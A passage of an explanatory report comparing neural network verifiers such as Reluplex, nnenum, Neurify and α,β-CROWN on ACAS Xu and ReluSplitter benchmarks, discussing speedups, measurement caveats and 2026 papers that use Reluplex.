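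Parallelism has an even larger effect. With start-up included, nnenum is about 420 to more than 740 times faster than Reluplex on these three properties. If nnenum kept all 64 virtual processors busy, Reluplex would use only about 7 to 12 times as much processor time. The true ratio is probably higher, because a query that finishes in a fifth of a second can hardly keep 64 processors busy.

Progress since 2018 also looks uneven. Neurify took 459 seconds on property 1 using a server with 8 cores, about as long as nnenum took in 2026 with 64 virtual processors. Neurify had already been faster on property 1 in nnenum's own tests in 2020. On property 3, Neurify took 601 seconds and nnenum took 55, including start-up.

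For the properties that Katz and colleagues tried on only one network, the time limit gives a lower bound on the speedup. Reluplex took 180,288 seconds on property 6. Three tools solved all 186 queries in 2026, so each settled property 6 within the limit of about two minutes, at least 1,400 times faster than Reluplex. The same tools settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. The totals of true and false answers imply that property 7 is false.

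Recent results help resolve the disagreement between Katz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues over how many of the 36 networks satisfy property 2. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum all proved the property on two of the 36, and the other 34 had counterexamples. This supports Wang and colleagues' count, so at least one of the original Reluplex counterexamples was almost certainly spurious.

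### Why the new times are a weak measure of speed

Many of the 2026 times have a minimum that depends little on how hard the query is. On the 42 networks where property 3 is true, NeuralSAT always took between 11 and 14 seconds, although nnenum solved most of the same queries in less than half a second. NNV always took at least 17 seconds. NNV's developers explain that it tests a fixed number of sample inputs for counterexamples before looking for a proof. NeuralSAT may have a similar first step.

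Such a step makes sense under the current rules, because a tool that spends ten seconds looking for a counterexample loses no points if it still finishes the proof within 116 seconds. These times don't show that NeuralSAT's proof method is 50 times slower than nnenum's. The developers might use quite different settings if the test rewarded speed.

Success rates on ACAS Xu no longer distinguish the best tools either, since at least three solved every query in both years. SuperSimple solved 92 of the 186 queries without splitting. A high success rate on the suite is now weak evidence that a verifier is among the best, but the suite is still useful for finding faults and checking that a new tool works.

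### What became of the Oxford suite

The competition included the Oxford group's convolutional queries in a version called Oval21. By 2025, they were no longer a separate suite, but some remain in ReluSplitter, which takes queries from older suites, including ACAS Xu and Oval21, and makes them harder without changing their answers.

ReluSplitter does this by turning settled ReLUs into undecided ones. For example, suppose a unit's input $x$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit simply outputs $x$. The same value can be written as

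$$x = \max(0,\, x - 2) - \max(0,\, 2 - x) + 2.$$

Both of the new ReLUs are undecided because $x - 2$ can take either sign. The network's output is unchanged, but verification now involves case splits that the original did not require. As with TwinStream, the two units are closely related, and a method that treats each ReLU separately may not account for this.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 ReluSplitter queries, PyRAT solved 77 and nnenum solved 24. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in a new selection, and PyRAT solved 94. The two selections may differ in difficulty, so the change can't be credited entirely to better tools. The published totals combine the Oxford queries with the rest, and original networks with altered ones, so we can't tell from them how much faster the original Oxford queries have become.

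### Reluplex in papers from 2026

Reluplex is still in use, but not always as a baseline. *Conv-Reluplex*, posted in November 2026, uses it as a component, running it on the last, fully connected layers of an image classifier. If Reluplex finds a counterexample there, *Conv-Reluplex* works backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to construct an image that should produce it.

The paper reports no running times and claims no speedup over Reluplex or any other verifier. It states that the method can handle only fairly small networks at present. Its robustness results also differ from those in earlier speed comparisons, because it allows changes to the features that the convolutional layers extract, not to the pixels. In one test, the classifier's answer for a handwritten "6" was safe for changes of up to 0.2 in each feature but not for changes of up to 0.3. Those numbers can't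 be compared with a pixel radius such as MIPVerify's 0.1.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses ACAS Xu but compares its method with newer programs, giving average times per network of 5.9 seconds for NNV, 3.1 for α-CROWN and 0.16 for CORA. These times are for computing output ranges, not for deciding whether a property holds. A fast method may give wide ranges, so the paper also lists the width of each method's ranges. Early speedup figures for incomplete verifiers were often reported without these widths.

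*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses property 2 to estimate how likely a violation is, rather than to determine whether one exists. It reports that a parallel version of its new method is 4.8 times faster on average than a non-parallel version. This speedup is far smaller than the ones from 2018, but it is much easier to interpret because only the parallelism changes.
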